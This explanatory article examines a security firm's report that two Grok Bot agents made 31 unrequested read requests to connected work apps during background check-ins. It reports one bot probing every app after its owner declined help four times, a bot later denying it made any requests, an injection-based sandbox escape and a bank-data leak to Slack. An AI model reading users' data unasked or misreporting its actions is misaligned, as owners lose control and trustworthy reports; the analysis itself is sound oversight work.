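# Grok Bot's unprompted requests for company data: what NewCore found in November 2026

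## What is Grok Bot, and what does connecting it to work accounts allow?

Grok Bot is an AI agent for office work from xAI, the company that develops the Grok language models. In November 2026 the security firm NewCore reported that two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts had made 31 requests to work apps over five days without anyone asking them to. All the requests were to read data, and a NewCore service between the bots and the apps held them until they expired. One of the bots later said it had made no requests.

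Ido Hoorvitch of NewCore raised the issue of Grok Bot's unprompted requests for company data. None of the 31 requests got through, so the bots only attempted unapproved actions, although Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) described an agent that executes them in the background. The bots could make the requests only because their users had earlier connected them to work apps, and the case is hard to judge without knowing what access such a connection gives.

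### An agent with a computer of its own

xAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026. The launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), presents it as a "team of always-on agents" that people message the way they would text a colleague. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also operate software because its language model runs inside a program that carries out the model's instructions. The program returns the result of each instruction to the model, which then picks the next step.

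At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use Grok Bot, and larger enterprises had to join a waitlist. By mid-November, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, every member of a self-serve Cursor Teams plan had access without a special seat or a request to an administrator. On Cursor's Enterprise plan, an administrator still had to switch it on. An employee at a smaller company could therefore start using Grok Bot before anyone responsible for security had considered it.

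xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Its launch post for Grok Bot uses the name SpaceXAI, and its later pages use SpaceXSI, but all three names refer to the same developer. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, began as a separate startup. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, Cursor was developing Grok Bot while SpaceX was still buying Cursor. Cursor also built Grok 4.5, one of the Grok-branded language models, according to Gergely in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. People still sign in to Grok Bot with a Cursor account, and Cursor's servers hold the credentials for the apps they connect.

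The bots work on a computer in the cloud, which SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot* describes as a persistent virtual machine with a browser, a file system and a terminal for typed commands. The work continues when the user closes their laptop, and files and logins carry over from one task to the next. A user can run several bots at once, such as one for the inbox and another for expenses, and each keeps its own conversation and role. But they all share one machine, so if the expenses bot has signed in to a bank's website, the inbox bot can use the same session.

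xAI does not hide this. Each bot gets its own screen, but SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* warns that the screens are "not separate security boundaries" and tells users to keep off the computer any file or credential that one of their bots should not have. The firm boundary lies between users, each of whom has a dedicated, hardware-isolated machine. The sharing within one account had already gone wrong by October 2026, when a chief executive's bank balances ended up in the company's Slack, as Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*.

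### From a sign-in page to a standing permission

A bot can reach a work account through its browser, using a login the user has left there. It can also use a connected app, an outside service such as Gmail or Slack that the user has authorised it to access. NewCore's finding concerns connected apps.

Connecting an account usually takes a few clicks. To connect Gmail, for example, the user picks it from a list of apps in Grok Bot and chooses to authorise it. A Google page then opens, where the user signs in and agrees to the access that Grok requests. Google then issues a token, a string of characters that software can present in place of a password. The token is tied to a particular account and set of permissions. This exchange follows the OAuth standard, which most large online services use. Railway, a company that hosts software, gives its customers much the same procedure for Grok Bot.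 They open the Railway page in the app, click a button to authenticate, and complete the sign-in in the browser.

The bot never receives the token. Cursor keeps it on its own server and attaches it when the bot makes a request. This is a sensible precaution because the bot cannot paste the token into a chat or expose it to a malicious website. However, the bot can still make any request the token's permissions allow, and so can the user's other bots, because xAI makes a connected app available to all of them.

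How much a token permits depends on the app and on the person. A connected app can do only what the user's own account can do in that service, so a bot cannot open a file that its user cannot open. Within that limit the access is broad, as SpaceXSI's descriptions of some common workplace apps make clear:

| Connected app | What a bot can read | What a bot can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Mail anywhere in the connected mailbox, with search | Drafts, sent mail and labels |
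| Google Calendar | Any calendar the user can see | Events and replies to invitations, on calendars the user can edit |
| Slack | Messages, as the connected user | Posts under the user's name, in channels where the user can post |
| Microsoft Power BI | Workspaces, reports and datasets | Nothing |

SpaceXSI's *Settings and notifications* says users can turn individual functions of an app on or off, so in principle somebody could keep mail search and turn off sending. Google and Microsoft both let a company's administrator block outside apps that the administrator hasn't approved, and an employee can't get past such a block by trying again. Once a Google administrator has marked Grok as trusted for a group of employees, those employees can connect their own mail, calendars and documents.

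The permission also isn't tied to the task that prompted it. If someone connects Gmail on a Monday so that a bot can find one invoice, the bot still has access to the mailbox on Friday. Access generally lasts until someone withdraws it, though some services limit it. Stripe, which handles payments, ends every connection a fixed time after sign-in. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises users to uninstall a connector they no longer need and also revoke its authorisation in the source service. Deleting a bot doesn't end the access, because the connector belongs to the account. A token also doesn't record why the bot is using it, so a request with a valid token looks the same to Google whether or not the user asked for it.

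### What happens in a single request

A connector is software that links an agent to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering functions to a language model. A service runs an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. Replit, a coding platform with its own connectors, distinguishes this from the older arrangement, in which a connector uses a service's API, the interface it provides for other programs. With MCP, developers do not have to write a new link for every pairing of agent and service, and tools are very easy to add. A Grok Bot user can ask a bot to install an app from xAI's catalogue, or to add an MCP server from outside the catalogue by giving its address.

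Suppose, for example, that a user asks a bot whether Thursday afternoon is free. The message starts a turn, one cycle in which the agent takes in context, decides what to do and may call a tool. The context here includes the question, the earlier conversation and the list of available tools. The model picks the calendar tool and fills in Thursday's date and the hours from noon to six. Cursor's server adds the token and passes the request to Google, which returns the events. The model then replies that there is a meeting at two.

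That was a read request, which fetches data without changing it. If the user then tells the bot to move the meeting to three, the bot has to make a write request, which alters the calendar and probably notifies the other people invited. Write requests are more obviously dangerous, since a wrong one can delete a file or email a customer. A mailbox's owner has little reason to notice a read request, because the mailbox looks the same afterwards even though a copy of some message is now in the agent's context. All 31 requests that NewCore found were read requests.

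The model making the choice in this example may not be Grok. In October 2026 Musk announced that the product would also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*. Users cannot choose the model, because Grok Bot selects one for each task. According to SpaceXSI, a company's restrictions on which models its staff may use in Cursor do not apply to Grok Bot. The model can change from one request to the next, and the app does not show which one it used, so it is risky to treat a Grok Bot's behaviour as evidence about the Grok models.

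After the model chooses an action and before Grok Bot sends the request, a built-in check called Auto Review uses a model to examine the action and either lets it run or asks the user first. It is on by default, and users can add their own rules, such as requiring the bot to ask before it sends any external email. But SpaceXSI states that most actions run without a question, and recommends using Auto Review alongside narrow permissions, not in place of them. This seems right, because a token determines what the bot is able to do, while Auto Review judges each time whether to interrupt the user. Interrupting people at every calendar lookup would defeat the purpose of the product.

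### Why people want an agent that works while they are away

A turn can start with a message from the user or from another bot on the same account, which can hand over a task. A routine can also start one. Routines are recurring tasks that the user sets up for the bot, and they run at set times or when an event occurs, such as a new message in a Slack channel. SpaceXSI's *Skills and routines* gives the example of a report on at-risk customers every weekday at 8 a.m., with an instruction not to contact any of them. A bot can have up to 50 routines, with as little as five minutes between scheduled runs, and they run even when the user's laptop is closed. The platform can also start a turn without a message or a routine. These turns are called background check-ins, and they matter a great deal to NewCore's case.

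SpaceXAI gives several examples of what a bot can do with connected work accounts. One is a morning briefing, for which a bot goes through mail, calendar, Slack and documents and puts the results in a single post. In another, a salesperson asks for research on five prospective customers, with draft emails ready for approval by the next morning. SpaceXAI says its own operations bot finds seats for new employees and processes invoices that arrive in Gmail, while its sales bot copies notes from call transcripts into the customer database and drafts the follow-ups. These jobs are appealing to hand over because people tend to put them off. Each also involves several accounts, so an agent that had to wait for its user to log in and approve every lookup would save much less time.

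The most specific account comes from xAI's customer support team. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes one bot that watches the support queue for a sudden rise in similar complaints and alerts staff, and another that closes the related tickets once an incident is over. On 18 September the second bot cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes. Answering them one by one would previously have taken hours. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and none of them includes how often a bot got something wrong. They do explain why a buyer would accept broad, lasting permissions, since a bot can't watch a queue overnight if its access ends when its user goes home.

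In nearly all of these examples, somebody asked for the work. The salesperson set the task before going to bed, the support team gave the first bot its queue to watch, and an engineer reviewed and approved the batch of 204 tickets before it went out. A customer could reasonably want a bot that works unattended without wanting one that starts work unasked, but xAI was selling both. Its launch post already promised bots that would become more proactive over time, "picking up work before you need to ask". When version 1.0 came out on 2 November 2026, the summary at the top of SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) advertised bots that "take on work without being asked", although the text below it describes a milder behaviour, in which a bot recognises work that needs doing and offers to take it on.

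## What did NewCore record, and how good is the evidence?

NewCore makes an agent gateway, a service that sits between an AI agent and its connected apps, logs each request, and can hold or refuse it. Two NewCore employees had Grok Bots whose apps ran through that gateway, so the company could count the bots' requests. The log is good evidence that the bots sent the requests, but weaker evidence that nobody had asked them to. It is a poor guide to how often bots at other companies make unprompted requests.

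### A company that sells control over agents

Israeli security firms published three studies of Grok products within about a month, including NewCore's, according to קאהאן (2026) in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. NewCore sells companies a way to keep track of their AI agents, which is meant to address the agents' unpredictability, according to oracore.dev's *NewCore turns AI agents into managed identities*. A conventional program, such as a job that calls the same service every night, behaves predictably, so a company can give it a token and mostly forget about it. An agent can take a different path each time, retry, call other tools and keep running after the person who set it up has gone on holiday.

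In the article's example, a team lends a coding agent somebody's personal token. This works for a couple of weeks. Then people forget where the token is, another team copies the arrangement, and nobody can say what the agent can access, who approved it or how to shut it off quickly. NewCore proposes managing the agent itself, as a company manages an employee's account, instead of managing the tokens it uses.

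The count comes from NewCore's own gateway, and reports of bots looking for company data unprompted help sell such a product. Security firms often sell protection against the problems they research, and that doesn't make the log false. xAI runs the bots and presumably has its own records, so NewCore would have taken a considerable risk by inventing requests. xAI does not appear to have disputed the number, but that is weak evidence for it, because xAI's representatives did not respond to requests for comment, according to Ubergizmo.

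The commercial interest is more likely to have affected what NewCore chose to publish and how it described its findings. If the two bots had done nothing for five days, NewCore probably wouldn't have published a report.

### One request, from the bot to its expiry

Suppose a bot starts a turn at four in the morning and the model requests its user's calendar. Normally, Google would return the day's events almost at once. NewCore's gateway instead logs and holds the request, and the bot's owner gets an alert. If the owner approves the request within three minutes, the gateway passes it on to Google and the bot gets the events. Otherwise, the request expires.

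A request therefore fails unless somebody approves it. This is a sensible default for a security product, since nobody may be available to review a request when it arrives. It also means that an expired request is not evidence that a person reviewed and rejected it.

The gateway can only hold requests that pass through it. If the employees had used xAI's own Gmail connector in the usual way, their bots' requests would have gone straight from Cursor's server to Google, bypassing the gateway. So the employees must have connected their apps through the gateway, perhaps by giving Grok Bot the gateway's address as an MCP server.

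With this arrangement, the gateway would not record mail that a bot read in its browser. The set-up also differs a little from an ordinary customer's. A language model chooses tools partly by their names and descriptions, so if the gateway's descriptions differ from those of xAI's connectors, a bot might call the tools more or less often than it otherwise would.

### Thirty-one requests, none of them answered

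Over the five days, the gateway logged 31 requests to read data in Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Slack, Notion (a document and note-taking service), and GitHub (where software teams keep their code). Some came while the employee's laptop was closed, and some in the early morning.

This works out at about three requests per bot per day, but the requests could have been very unevenly spread. A bot that made thirty requests in one night and one more four days later would have the same average, and that pattern would suggest a bot stuck on one failed job more than one that regularly looks for company data.

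A closed laptop does not show that a request was unprompted. SpaceXAI has offered Grok Bot on iOS as well as desktop since its launch, so a user can message a bot from a phone while the laptop is shut, and routines can also run while it is shut. The early-morning requests are somewhat better evidence that the employee was not typing instructions at the time, but a routine could also run at that hour.

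The gateway did not pass on any of the 31 requests, so no messages, files or calendar entries came back.

Some of the coverage blurs the difference between requesting data and obtaining it. Ubergizmo does not mention that the gateway held the requests, so a reader could easily conclude that the bots had been reading employees' mail. The ynet article is more accurate on this point, because it says the agents tried to reach mail and calendars.

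The same requests would probably have succeeded on an account without a gateway. The user has already authorised the app, and Ubergizmo reports that Grok Bot asks for permission before it writes data or changes something in an app, which suggests that it usually reads without asking. This inference is reasonable, but NewCore's log does not prove it. The log also does not show what the bots would have done with the data. They might have prepared a helpful summary for the user, or found nothing of interest and stopped.

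### Had anyone asked?

A gateway can record that a request arrived, but it can't show whether anyone asked the bot to make it. To establish that nobody had, NewCore had to compare its log with everything else that could have started a turn, including the employee's messages, any routines and any tasks handed over by another bot. A request could also follow from something a colleague typed, because SpaceXSI says people can share some Grok Bots with their team and work with them in Slack or Microsoft Teams. That is less likely here because the two bots were on individual employees' accounts.

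NewCore attributes the requests to background check-ins, the turns that the platform starts by itself. xAI's own statements give this explanation decent support. xAI support confirmed to NewCore that the check-ins exist, and the company had already written publicly about unprompted activity. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), published two months before NewCore contacted support, lists "work that starts without a prompt" among the things the product was designed for. It also treats when an agent's work should become visible as a decision for the designers.

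An attacker could also make a bot send requests that its user never asked for, but there is little reason to suppose that happened here. At the start of November, Omri Segev Moyal of the security firm Profero reported that a single malicious instruction could break out of a Grok Bot's isolated workspace and take control of the server. As קאהאן explains, an attacker could then take over connected services such as mail and calendars. The log of a hijacked bot might look a lot like NewCore's. However, NewCore does not blame an attacker, and background check-ins could explain the requests. It would also be odd for an attacker with that much control to send 31 requests through a gateway that alerts the owner each time.

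The bots probably acted without being asked, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that they made the requests. That conclusion depends on NewCore having properly checked its employees' messages and routines, and on xAI's general confirmation that check-ins happen. xAI's confirmation does not show that a check-in produced each of the 31 requests.

### Could the gateway have raised the count?

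Holding a request may cause more requests. Retrying is an obvious next step after a failed tool call, and oracore.dev mentions it as one of the things that set agents apart from simpler programs. A bot that requests Thursday's calendar would get it on the first try on an ordinary account, but behind the gateway it might wait three minutes, get nothing and send the request again.

If each original request led to one retry, the 31 requests would amount to about 16 separate attempts to look something up. With two retries each, there would be about ten. Retries could also occur hours apart, because a check-in that fails to read the calendar leaves the job undone, and the next check-in may try again.

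The bots may also have been following up on tasks that employees had given them earlier. SpaceXSI says of version 1.0 that bots "can follow up on unfinished tasks". Suppose an employee asks a bot on Monday to find a document, misses the alert, and lets the request expire. If the bot looks for the document again during a check-in on Tuesday night, it is still acting on Monday's instruction, even though nobody prompted it that night. The gateway would have caused the follow-up by leaving the task unfinished. NewCore would be right that the platform had started the turn, but a reader would probably find this less alarming than a bot searching a mailbox on its own initiative.

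Retries can't explain the first request in any series, and they don't easily explain why the requests covered six different apps. A bot that can't search Gmail will sometimes try Slack for the same information, but it is harder to see why a failed calendar lookup would lead it to GitHub.

The gateway may also have lowered the count, because a successful read often leads to several more. An agent that searches a mailbox opens some of the messages it finds and may then follow a link to a file in Google Drive. Each of these steps is a separate request, and none of them can happen if the search expires. A bot without a gateway might therefore have made far more than 31 requests in the same five days. The count comes from two bots whose reads all failed, so it is not a sound estimate of how many reads an ordinary Grok Bot makes.

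### What would settle the doubts

Two bots are a small sample, but they are enough to show that Grok Bot can behave in this way. They also suggest that the behaviour isn't extremely rare. If only one bot in ten did this, the chance that two bots chosen at random would both do it is one in a hundred. But NewCore did not choose its bots at random. Both belonged to employees of the same company, who may have connected similar apps and used their bots for similar work. Other companies may also have watched their bots, seen nothing unusual and published nothing. No other team appears to have published a replication.

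The gateway's log would largely settle whether the requests were retries, if it records when each request was made and what the bot asked for. Identical requests that arrive just after the previous one expires are almost certainly retries, while different requests that arrive at regular intervals would look much more like separate check-ins. Comparing the log with the two bots' full chat histories and lists of routines would show whether any request concerned a task the employee had set earlier.

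A record of what started each turn would be even better, and xAI is the most likely to have one. The chat can't provide this record because, according to Ubergizmo, background check-ins don't appear in it. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) reports that the enterprise version, which xAI launched in September, comes with audit controls. If these cover background check-ins and the requests made during them, a company could compare xAI's records with those from its own gateway.

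Anyone with a few Grok Bot accounts could also repeat the test. They would set up new accounts with invented emails and documents, connect the same six apps, create no routines and send the bots no messages. The gateway would hold every request from some of the bots, as NewCore's did, and log requests from the others but let them through, which is harmless when the data are invented. Comparing the two groups would show whether holding requests raises or lowers the count. For a third group, they could turn off proactive messages, using a switch xAI added on 12 November that stops background check-ins. If the requests continued, something other than check-ins would have to be causing at least some of them.

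Such a test would need more than two bots, should preferably run for more than five days, and should record the software version in use. Profero counted more than 240 updates to Grok Bot in a little over 75 days, קאהאן reports, or about three a day. At that rate the software may have changed about fifteen times while NewCore was watching, so a different result in December would not by itself show that NewCore had been wrong.

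## Why did the bot act when nobody had asked it to?

A language model produces output only when a program sends it input, so if a bot searches a mailbox at four in the morning, software on a server must have sent it input. In a background check-in, the platform's software does this without needing a message or a routine from the user.

xAI does mention check-ins in its documentation. According to xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, each user has a primary bot, their main point of contact, which "checks in with you on its own" and coordinates work with the other bots. Most readers would probably take this to mean that the bot sends a message now and then. Ubergizmo reports that neither the documentation nor the changelog mentions that check-ins can involve connected apps.

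### What happens during a check-in

xAI hasn't published a full description of a check-in, but its documentation and NewCore's account together give a reasonable outline.

First, the platform's servers start a turn and send the model its context. This includes the recent chat and the list of tools, and probably the bot's memory. A Grok Bot saves the user's preferences, facts about them, any lasting rules they have set, and a dated log of the work it has done with them. The bot chooses what to save.

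The model then decides what might be useful. Suppose the log shows that the user asked for help with a contract renewal on Tuesday and the customer had promised an answer by Thursday. In a check-in early on Thursday, the model might search Gmail for the customer's reply, then check the calendar for a meeting about the contract. Cursor's server attaches the user's token to each lookup, as it would if the user had asked. The service returns the results to the model, which can make another request, write to the user, or end the turn.

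In this example, the bot has to search the mailbox to determine whether there is anything worth reporting. If the customer hasn't replied, the bot may write nothing, and the user has no reason to suspect a search. Check-ins could therefore produce many more reads than messages. This may have been especially true of NewCore's bots, because the gateway held every lookup, so they had nothing to report.

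xAI describes check-ins only for the primary bot, so NewCore's two bots may each have been their owner's primary bot. A check-in could still involve other bots on the same account if the primary bot hands them a task, but the user can see that kind of handoff in the conversation, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*.

### Why closing the laptop makes no difference

Some agents run on a computer that the user maintains, and they stop when that computer is off. Reza (2026) found Grok Bot much easier to start than OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, because OpenClaw had required setting up and maintaining another computer. People who use a bot through an app on their laptop could easily assume that the bot runs on the laptop and stops when they close the lid.

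xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* calls Grok Bot's desktop and mobile apps "thin clients". They show the chat and collect the user's approvals. According to xAI's security documentation, the apps send each request to Cursor's servers, the bot works on the user's cloud computer, and the prompts go to a model provider. A check-in doesn't require the user's app to send anything to Cursor.

The user's own computer matters in a few cases. A bot can run commands on it, though by default it has to ask each time. Users can also send the cloud computer's web traffic through their desktop, and a company on the Enterprise plan can make this compulsory. With that setting on, the bot can't open the affected websites while all of the user's computers are disconnected. It could probably still make a request to Gmail through a connector, because that request comes from Cursor's connector servers,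 not the cloud computer.

### A message, a routine and a check-in

A check-in differs from a user's message or a routine both in who decided that the work should happen and in what the user can find afterwards:

| What starts the turn | Who decided that the work should happen | What the user can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A message from the user | The user, at that moment | The message and the bot's reply |
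| A routine | The user, when setting up the routine | The instruction, the schedule and a record of recent runs |
| A background check-in | xAI, by building check-ins into the product, and the model, by choosing what to look up | Any message the bot sends, but no record of the check-in itself |

Users create routines by asking for them in the chat. They can open each routine to read its instruction and see what starts it. On a phone, the run history also shows whether each recent run succeeded or why it failed. SpaceXSI says the app keeps the 20 most recent records for each routine. That covers almost three weeks of a daily routine, but less than two hours of one that runs every five minutes.

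An outside event can start a routine only if the user has already set that routine up. For example, according to Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, a Grok Bot can have its own email address, but mail sent there doesn't activate the bot unless the user has set up a routine to monitor incoming mail.

Routines can still go badly wrong. Shane Mac, the chief executive whose bank balances ended up in Slack, had asked an agent for a monthly report on his finances, to be posted only in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he shared with his agents. On its first run, the agent posted the report in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team" (Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). But Mac had asked for the report, so he could at least tell which task had gone wrong. After a check-in, the user has no such instruction to go back to, and may have connected the app weeks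 earlier for some other purpose.

xAI is also more careful about routines that run for a long time without supervision. If a user has been away for a long period, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep their routines running, and pause them if it gets no answer. SpaceXSI says this is to control unattended usage. Its pages on routines and settings describe no similar pause for check-ins, and until 12 November users had no switch to turn check-ins off.

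### How Auto Review treats reads and changes

Auto Review could in principle have stopped the bots' requests, because it also covers the use of connected apps. It can let an action run, ask the user, or refuse the action, according to Cursor's *Security FAQ*. When it asks, the bot puts a card in the chat showing the proposed action and waits for an answer. If the work began in the background, the card expires after 30 minutes and the bot doesn't take the action, but a card for work that began with a chat message has no time limit.

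SpaceXSI says that most actions run on their own, but it doesn't state a rule that only changes need approval and read-only actions don't. Its advice to users does suggest such a distinction. It recommends setting explicit limits on sending messages, publishing, spending money, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms, and it treats read-only tasks as a safe way to start. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), a guide for small teams, likewise describes bots that stop for approval before they send, publish, pay or delete.

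However, Grok Bot doesn't always ask before it makes a change. A post in Slack is a write request, yet Mac learned of his post from a colleague who had seen it, so presumably no card had appeared. On 11 October, four days after Ancell reported the leak, xAI changed the product so that a bot asks before it shares bank or brokerage data anywhere else, according to Copes. Copes doesn't mention a bot asking before it reads the data.

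Auto Review also considers what the user has asked for, counting only the user's own messages and not instructions in emails or on web pages. This could make it stricter during a check-in, when the user may not have made a request that fits the action. xAI already distinguishes between requested and unrequested email when a bot sends from its own address. The bot can send an email that the user asks for in the chat once Auto Review allows it, but an email from a routine, or from other work that the user didn't start with that request, stays a draft until the user presses Send. SpaceXSI describes no equivalent rule for reading.

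Auto Review acts before a bot uses an app, so any request it stopped would never have reached NewCore's gateway. All 31 requests in NewCore's log did reach the gateway, so either Auto Review let them through or it wasn't running. Users can turn it off, and xAI also leaves it out for shared team bots in chats where nobody can answer an approval, unless an administrator enforces it. NewCore's bots were on individual accounts, where Auto Review is on by default, so it probably let the requests through. If it had prompted the employees for approval first, they should have found cards in their chats.

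This makes it more likely that an unprompted read would have succeeded on an ordinary account. Once Auto Review had let a request through, the only check left would have been the service's own check of the token, and the user had already granted that access. This is still an inference, because nobody observed such a read. Auto Review might treat xAI's own Gmail connector differently from tools that come through an outside gateway, and the employees might have given their bots more freedom than most users do.

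Users can make Auto Review stricter about reading, for example by adding a rule that a bot must ask before it reads their email. SpaceXSI says that such rules always stop a matching action. If a check-in then tried to search the mailbox at 4:00 a.m., the card would expire at 4:30 and the search wouldn't happen. But users wouldn't think to write the rule unless they knew that check-ins can read email.

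### Other agents that work unattended

Many people already let agents work unattended. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on engineers who have set up OpenClaw to fix failing tests and propose code changes while they're away from their desks. These agents work alone for long stretches, but on jobs the engineers gave them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has routines that run on a schedule or in response to an event. Anthropic gives the example of a routine that reviews proposed code changes every night and whenever a new one arrives. The owner of a company's account can disable routines for all members, which also stops existing routines from running.

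Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, is closer to Grok Bot. Each of its bots has its own role and memory, and the bots can message one another and run recurring routines. Users can list these routines from the command line, according to Nous Research's *Bot Mode*.

In these examples, a person has set up the work that the agent does unattended. The model still chooses the steps, so a vaguely worded routine could lead it to read things the user didn't expect. But the user can find the routine and reword or delete it. Grok Bot could still make requests overnight after a user had deleted every routine, because its check-ins don't depend on routines.

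### What xAI hasn't published about check-ins

xAI hasn't published how often check-ins run. NewCore's count doesn't reveal this either, since one check-in might produce several requests or none. If each bot had a check-in every half hour, the two bots would have had 480 between them over the five days, and at most about one in fifteen would have led to a request. If each bot had one check-in a day, there would have been only ten, with about three requests in each. In the first case the model would rarely have tried to read anything. In the second, trying to read the user's apps would have been a normal part of a check-in.

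xAI hasn't published the prompt that starts a check-in either, and that prompt would do the most to explain the bots' behaviour. If xAI tells the model to look through the connected apps for anything urgent, the bots were following its instructions, and the requests were unprompted only in the sense that the user hadn't asked for them. If xAI only asks the model whether there is anything to tell the user, the decision to search six different apps was much more the model's own. If xAI tells the model to continue unfinished work, many of the requests might stem from something the user had once asked for.

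xAI also hasn't disclosed which model runs the check-ins. SpaceXSI notes that the settings offer no choice of model, so an outside researcher can't keep it fixed while testing the bot. xAI might use a cheaper model for background work than for conversation, in which case the bot's behavior in chat would be a poor guide to what it does overnight.

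## Did the bot keep going after it was told to stop?

One of NewCore's two bots tried to reach its owner's apps after the owner had turned down its offers of help four times. According to NewCore, the owner refused to give the bot recurring work, which is different from ordering it to do nothing on its own. People often say the user told the bot four times to stop, and Ubergizmo describes an agent that "ignores user commands to stop", but both descriptions go further than NewCore's account.

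### Four offers and four refusals

The owner had given this bot real work to do. The bot offered four times to take on a recurring task, and the owner said no each time. The bot then said it would stop offering. About 15 hours later, it tried to reach every app it had ever been connected to. NewCore's gateway held these requests like all the others, so the bot got nothing back.

Offers of recurring work are a normal part of using Grok Bot. Copes describes the usual path, in which a user asks for a task once, saves the steps as a reusable skill if the result is good, and then schedules the skill. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes setting up a bot that looks for new customer support tickets every fifteen minutes, so one decision by the user leads to 96 checks a day. A user who declines such an offer is saying that the task should remain a one-off.

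NewCore attributes the requests to background check-ins rather than to a routine, which would have appeared in the owner's list of routines. If the bot had created a routine anyway, it would clearly have gone against its owner.

The later requests are also hard to explain as a continuation of the owner's work. If the bot had been following up on one task, it would probably have started with the app that held the relevant email or document. Trying every app looks more like exploring, or testing which connections still worked. These requests were probably only a small part of NewCore's total of 31, though. The gateway logged requests to six apps, so one request to each would account for at most six.

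### What had the owner ruled out?

Suppose the bot had offered to prepare a sales summary every Monday. The owner could have refused in several ways:

- "No, I don't need that every week" turns down one task.
- "Stop suggesting recurring tasks" turns down all such offers.
- "Don't do anything unless I ask you to" forbids the bot from acting on its own.

Only the last of these sentences clearly covers a check-in that reads the owner's mail. Saying the first one four times doesn't give it the same meaning as the last, although the bot can learn something about the owner from the repetition.

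The exact words therefore matter, but Ubergizmo doesn't quote them. The best clue is the bot's reply. A promise to stop offering is a natural answer to someone who is tired of being offered things. If the owner had forbidden all independent action, the bot would probably have written that it would wait for instructions. The reply fits a refusal of recurring work much better than an order to stop acting, though it isn't conclusive, because a language model can misread a message and answer a milder version of it.

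The ynet article by קאהאן comes closer to this than Ubergizmo does. Its subheading says agents tried to reach mail and calendars even after users had refused. This is still a little misleading, because the four refusals came from one owner, and a reader could easily assume that the owner had refused access to the mail. But the owner had authorised the apps and, as far as NewCore's account goes, had not withdrawn that permission.

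The way Grok Bot works also supports the narrow reading. Check-ins don't depend on routines, so declining a routine doesn't stop them. On that reading, the bot did nothing its owner had forbidden.

However, this standard is hard on the owner, who may not have known about check-ins. According to Ubergizmo, a new user sees a brief message saying that the bot keeps working while they are away and interacts with connected apps. The message soon scrolls off the screen, and it doesn't explain that the platform will start turns by itself. An owner who believed that routines were the only way for a bot to work unattended could reasonably have thought that refusing them would prevent all unattended work.

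This owner would probably also have objected to the later requests. Someone who doesn't want a bot checking one app on a schedule probably doesn't want it checking all of them whenever it chooses. This isn't certain, because people may also turn down recurring tasks because they don't want another report to read or find the offers annoying. A good human assistant would have noticed the doubt and asked. So the bot probably acted against its owner's wishes, but there is no good evidence that it disobeyed an order.

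### Why a promise in the chat may not bind the platform

Even a clear order to stop might not have worked. Ubergizmo reports that users can't halt the check-ins through chat prompts, which makes sense given how such agents work.

The owner's fourth refusal started a turn. The model received the conversation and replied that it would stop offering. The app displayed the reply, and the turn ended. The model doesn't keep running after that, and no intention carries over to the next day. Unless the model also called a tool, for example to save a note in the bot's memory, the only trace of the promise was the reply in the chat.

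A separate program, the scheduler, starts each check-in. xAI hasn't published how its scheduler works, but a typical one uses the clock and the account's settings, not the conversation, so it would start the next check-in whether or not the model had promised anything. The model then decides afresh what to do, based on whatever text the platform gives it. Grok Bot can also switch models between tasks, so the next check-in could have run on a different company's model from the one that made the promise.

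Routines are different because a user can set them up by asking in the chat. The model calls a tool that changes the schedule, and the change lasts even if the model never has access to the conversation again. When NewCore wrote to support on 4 November, users had no setting to turn off check-ins. If the owner had asked the bot to switch them off, it could have agreed without being able to do it. Someone who had set up routines through the chat would reasonably expect it to control check-ins as well.

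An instruction in the chat could still have helped. If a user writes "never open my apps unless I ask", and the platform includes that sentence in each later turn, the model can begin a check-in, read the sentence and end the turn without requesting anything. The check-ins would continue harmlessly. Unlike a setting that stops the turn from starting, this depends on the model following the sentence every time.

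In its post on the design of Grok Bot, SpaceXAI observes that most AI products are built around a session that ends when the conversation stops. If a chatbot of that kind agrees to stop making suggestions, it can make more only while the user is there to see them. SpaceXAI wanted an agent that "can carry responsibility on its own" beyond any one session. Such an agent also needs a reliable way to retain the user's refusals after a session ends.

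### Where the refusal could have been lost

If the owner's refusal was broad enough to cover the later requests, or a sensible model should have taken it that way, then something went wrong between the chat and the check-in. The platform may not have stored the refusal in a form that later turns could use, or may have stored it but not loaded it into the new turn. Or the model may have received the refusal and gone ahead anyway. It is also possible that there was no technical fault, because the model took the refusal to be about offers and stopped making them.

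xAI could tell these apart by looking at what the bot had saved and at the text the model received when the check-in began:

| What happened | What the bot had saved | What the model received at the check-in |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal was not stored | No usable record of it | No mention of it |
| The refusal was stored but not loaded | A record of it | No mention of it |
| The model did not follow the refusal | A record of it | The refusal, in words that cover reading apps |
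| The model took the refusal to be only about offers | A record of it | The refusal, in words about recurring tasks or offers |

The bot chooses what goes into its memory, so it may not have saved the refusals. It might save its owner's preference for short reports but not a "no, thanks". But the refusals were also in the chat. Only 15 hours had passed, so they should still have been near the end of the conversation unless the owner had given the bot a lot more work in between.

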